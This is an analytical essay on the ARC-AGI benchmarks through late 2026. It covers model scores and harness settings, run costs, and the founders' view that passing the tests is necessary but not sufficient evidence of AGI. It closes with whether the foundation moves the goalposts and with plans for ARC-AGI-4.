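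Knoop's expectation that the games would "require new ideas" is much harder to assess. The methods known to have helped are better memory, longer reasoning and writing down rules, none of which was new in 2026. The models themselves also improved enormously, and their makers have not said how. The Decoder suggested that targeted data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, were plausible causes of the jump by Anthropic's Opus 5. If so, the companies reached these scores by using familiar training methods more intensively.

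They may also have trained on large numbers of similar games. Henry and colleagues had anticipated this and called it domain-specific overfitting, but they promised only to discount it "to the extent possible". As with the grid puzzles, keeping the games hidden can't rule it out. The low scores of models like Inkling 2 Small would fit this explanation and a real gap in ability equally well.

Judging by the public evidence, Knoop probably overestimated how much solving the games would depend on new ideas. There is no sign that any company has separated knowledge from reasoning, the one idea he named. But he didn't define what would count as a new idea, so nobody can show that he was wrong.

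### Solved by the report's definition

Henry and colleagues defined beating ARC-AGI-3 in advance as matching or exceeding human action efficiency on games the AI is seeing for the first time, averaged across all the private environments. With the Provider Adapter, Astra came within a tenth of a point of that threshold in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November. These runs covered only the 55 semi-private games, not the other half of the hidden games, which the foundation reserves for its competition.

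By two stricter standards, the test was still unsolved in December. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the Standard harness, 81.2%, and the best offline entry was almost 28 points short of the Grand Prize. Both scores were well above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. That comparison is loose, because the estimate comes from the public games and the foundation has contradicted itself about whether those are easier than the others. In its report, it called the hidden games much harder than the public ones, but in its later testing policy, it described the public games as harder than the semi-private set.

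The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for testing whether an AI can learn a new game in as few moves as a person, which was the report's question, because it gives the model something closer to a human player's memory. Its weakness is that outsiders can't read the reasoning it carries from one move to the next.

RHAE also does not measure cost, which was prominent in the foundation's case against o3. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $20 per game, including their attendance fee. Every Astra run with a published cost exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, and some cost more than four times that limit. Berman's run with Opus 5, under the easier conditions of the public set, cost about $22 per game.

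## Whether beating the tests is necessary but not sufficient evidence of AGI

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

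In effect, the foundation treats beating its tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence of AGI. That phrase comes from online commenters and appears in none of the four main posts in which the founders set out their position between December 2024 and September 2026, but it is a fair summary. The founders stated one half of it much more clearly than the other.

### The founders' own wording

When Chollet announced o3's scores in December 2024, he wrote that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI" and that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI". He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even the expensive version missed about 9% of the public puzzles, which ARC Prize described as straightforward for people. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), a forum summary of one of his talks, gives the same view of the later tests.

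The claim that beating the tests is necessary for AGI has to be inferred from separate statements. On 6 January 2025, Chollet wrote on Bluesky that failing ARC-AGI-1 signified "a near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations". Passing it, he wrote, showed that a system had some fluid intelligence, but "it says rather little about how intelligent your system is". When the foundation previewed ARC-AGI-3 later that year, it wrote of the gap between people and AI, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*).

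The definition of AGI that ARC Prize gave when it launched ARC-AGI-2 implies that beating the tests is necessary but not sufficient. The foundation proposed to measure AGI by "the set of tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI", and wrote that when nobody can find any more such tasks, "we will have achieved AGI." Chollet had already written in the o3 post that AGI will be here when making such tasks becomes "simply impossible".

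On this definition, each ARC test is a sample from the set. A system that fails a test isn't AGI, because the set isn't empty, but if it passes, other tasks may still remain in the set.

### Why a test can fall long before AGI arrives

Similarly, pilots must pass an eyesight test, but passing it doesn't show that someone can fly. The founders could therefore expect AI to beat a test soon without expecting AGI soon. In December 2025, Knoop wrote that getting AI to 85% on the grid puzzles was mostly an engineering problem. In the same post, he answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AGI had arrived and said that it still needed new ideas.

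Chollet has given dates for AGI, though the test announcements have not. In August 2025 he shortened his forecast to about five years, or around 2030. In March 2026, the month ARC-AGI-3 came out, he placed AGI in the early 2030s, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7.

The second remark allows for three or four more versions after ARC-AGI-3 in roughly four to seven years, or one every one to two years. Chollet presumably expected AI to beat ARC-AGI-3 well before AGI arrived, or there would be little need for so many successors. If AI beat ARC-AGI-3 quickly, that would therefore not by itself contradict his forecast for AGI. The remark doesn't give a date for when AI would beat the test, because the foundation can release a new version before AI has beaten the old one.

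How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising it was. If every AGI would pass, the rules of probability give a simple formula:

P(AGI, after a pass) = P(AGI, before) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose someone thinks a new model has a 2% chance of being AGI and a 50% chance of passing. If it passes, they should raise the 2% to 4%. If they had given it only a 10% chance of passing, they should raise the 2% to 20%.

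By this reasoning, Astra's result should have changed the foundation's views more than the solving of ARC-AGI-2 did. The foundation admitted that before launching ARC-AGI-3, it had expected action efficiency to "remain a dividing line between humans and AI". It thought that even an AI that solved a game would need to explore much more than a person. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. The foundation may have underestimated how far companies could get by training on similar games, in which case the surprise is better evidence about training than about general intelligence. The foundation gave no new date for AGI in its post on Astra.

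### Whether an AGI could fail

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found this puzzling because the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Sol had also beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed and a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended.

These results don't refute the founders. A system can prove a famous theorem and still be poor at working out an unfamiliar game. Knoop expected reasoning models to do well in fields like mathematics, because those fields have plenty of written knowledge and a way to check answers. Slay the Spire 2 is a better counterexample, but it is a sequel to a well-known game and its cards have their rules printed on them.

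Sol's case shows that a low score can come from the setup. OpenAI's two memory settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games without any change to the model. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on its reasoning setting. Its lowest score came from the "low" setting, and it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off. So the claim has to be that an AGI would pass *if tested fairly*, and people can disagree about what is fair.

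Chollet accepted OpenAI's two settings as legitimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* interpreted this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

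The foundation is stricter about future systems. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. This is partly reasonable, since a good general learner that loses its train of thought after every move ought to learn to take good notes. But the foundation defines AGI by comparison with people, and its human testers kept their memories between moves. People forced to start each move from their notes alone would probably need more actions too. A low Standard score is therefore poor evidence that a system learns less efficiently than a person.

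Another difficulty is that most people would miss the pass marks. The average tester scored well short of 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the average in the launch table is only 64.2% even on ARC-AGI-1, where the 85% mark came from. If general intelligence required 85%, the typical person wouldn't have it. Chollet's remark about a "near-total inability to adapt" only makes sense if failing means scoring close to zero.

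The founders reply that they compare AI with what people can do collectively. By their definition, AGI can acquire any skill that *a* human can, which is more than any individual manages. This is consistent, but it requires much more than "easy for humans" suggests. Henry and colleagues had ten people try each ARC-AGI-3 game and required two of them to finish it, so a game could qualify as easy even if eight out of ten people failed. They add that six or more people finished many of the games. Passing may well be necessary for AGI in the foundation's demanding sense, but it isn't necessary for matching an ordinary person, which is what many people mean by the term.

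### Passing without being general

The case for "not sufficient" is stronger. The best evidence is that models that passed one test, or their close relatives, did badly on the next, even though untrained people could solve its tasks. The o3 preview passed ARC-AGI-1, but the released o3 scored only a few percent on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.5 passed ARC-AGI-2 but scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

Narrow programs can also do well on these tests, so a good score is not enough to show AGI. Chollet mentioned in the o3 post that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries had scored 81% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, four points below the usual pass mark. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and A. Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle. It then trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. ARC Prize reports that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation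 set this way.

Someone similarly objected that Poetiq's system for ARC-AGI-2 might not transfer to practical work. According to The Decoder, Poetiq replied that its puzzle solver was specialised but that the larger system behind it was meant for general use. That may be so, but an ARC score alone can't establish it.

General-purpose models could also pass the tests through practice alone, and Knoop believed practice was already helping them on both grid tests. Henry and colleagues describe how this might work. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the test, solves them, and uses an automatic checker to discard wrong solutions. It then trains on its successful reasoning and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, it has trained on so many variations that a hidden puzzle may require little or no adaptation.

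Henry and colleagues also conclude more broadly that a reasoning model's ability depends on what it already knows about a field, while human reasoning does not. The claim about humans seems overstated, since people also reason much better about familiar subjects. But the test relies only on the weaker claim that people can usually make a start on a new kind of problem without having practised thousands like it.

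### Whether the foundation moves the goalposts

If AI passes a test and the foundation responds with a harder one, critics can fairly ask whether any result would satisfy the foundation. Henry and colleagues reply that the gap between AI and AGI is "definitionally a moving target". Knoop calls this approach a playbook, in which the tests keep improving in response to AI until nothing is left that is easy for people and hard for machines.

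Chollet stated his condition for AGI in December 2024, before ARC-AGI-2 was public, and it has stayed the same even though the tests have changed. In the same post, he said that work had begun on a third test with a completely different format, so the foundation didn't invent ARC-AGI-3 to deny GPT-5.5 a win.

Nobody can ever show that the condition has been met, because failing to think of a suitable task doesn't prove that none exists. Designers might run out of ideas before the gap closes, and Henry and colleagues report that thinking of new games was often the hardest part of making ARC-AGI-3. The gap might also never close, even if a machine had general intelligence. Visual illusions fool nearly everyone, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence, and a determined designer might always find some equivalent quirk in a machine.

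The phrase "as efficiently as a human" can also be interpreted in different ways. Astra used fewer actions than people did, but it cost more. The foundation estimated that a tester's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, compared with about $340 for Astra, although a company's price covers much more than electricity. If the foundation switched to measuring energy, it could keep denying for a very long time that AI had caught up. To their credit, Henry and colleagues had committed to counting actions before any system came close.

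The foundation can't dismiss high scores entirely, either. Henry and colleagues wrote that the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close leading models are to "human-level general intelligence". If the public was meant to conclude from 0.5% in March that AI was far from that level, then 100% in November has to mean that it is a good deal closer. The foundation partly accepts this, saying that Astra represents meaningful progress.

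The argument is therefore best settled on the day a new test comes out, before companies can train on its format. If existing models immediately matched people on several new tests that most people find easy, the founders would have few reasons left to say that AGI hadn't arrived. If Astra's successors scored near zero on such tests with their memory intact, Huang and Brockman would have to explain how an AGI could fail at something most people can do. The launch scores of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 strongly supported the founders' view.

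### ARC-AGI-4 and the "invention gap"

Faisal reports that the foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It targets what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. Case and Danger describe it as a test of open-ended innovation.

The choice follows from the limits of ARC-AGI-3. In its September post on Astra, ARC Prize noted that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. It said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.

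Knoop had already raised the demand for invention in December 2025, when he wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well within the realm of science fiction". A year later, by Faisal's account, the foundation was citing AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow as evidence that AI could exhaustively work through open problems once somebody had stated them formally. On this view, coming up with the problem or the concept is still a separate ability.

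That distinction is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with "easy for humans". Very few people have ever produced a paradigm-shifting idea. If ARC-AGI-4 requires one, most people will fail too, and a low AI score will not be evidence of the gap the foundation set out to measure. The test would have to require small inventions that ordinary people manage, such as improvising a tool or making up a workable rule for a game.

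Such inventions are hard to score because, unlike a grid puzzle or a game, they have no single correct answer or winning position to check against. If the foundation finds a reliable way to score originality automatically, companies can use a similar method to train their models. If it relies on human judges, people will argue about the scores.
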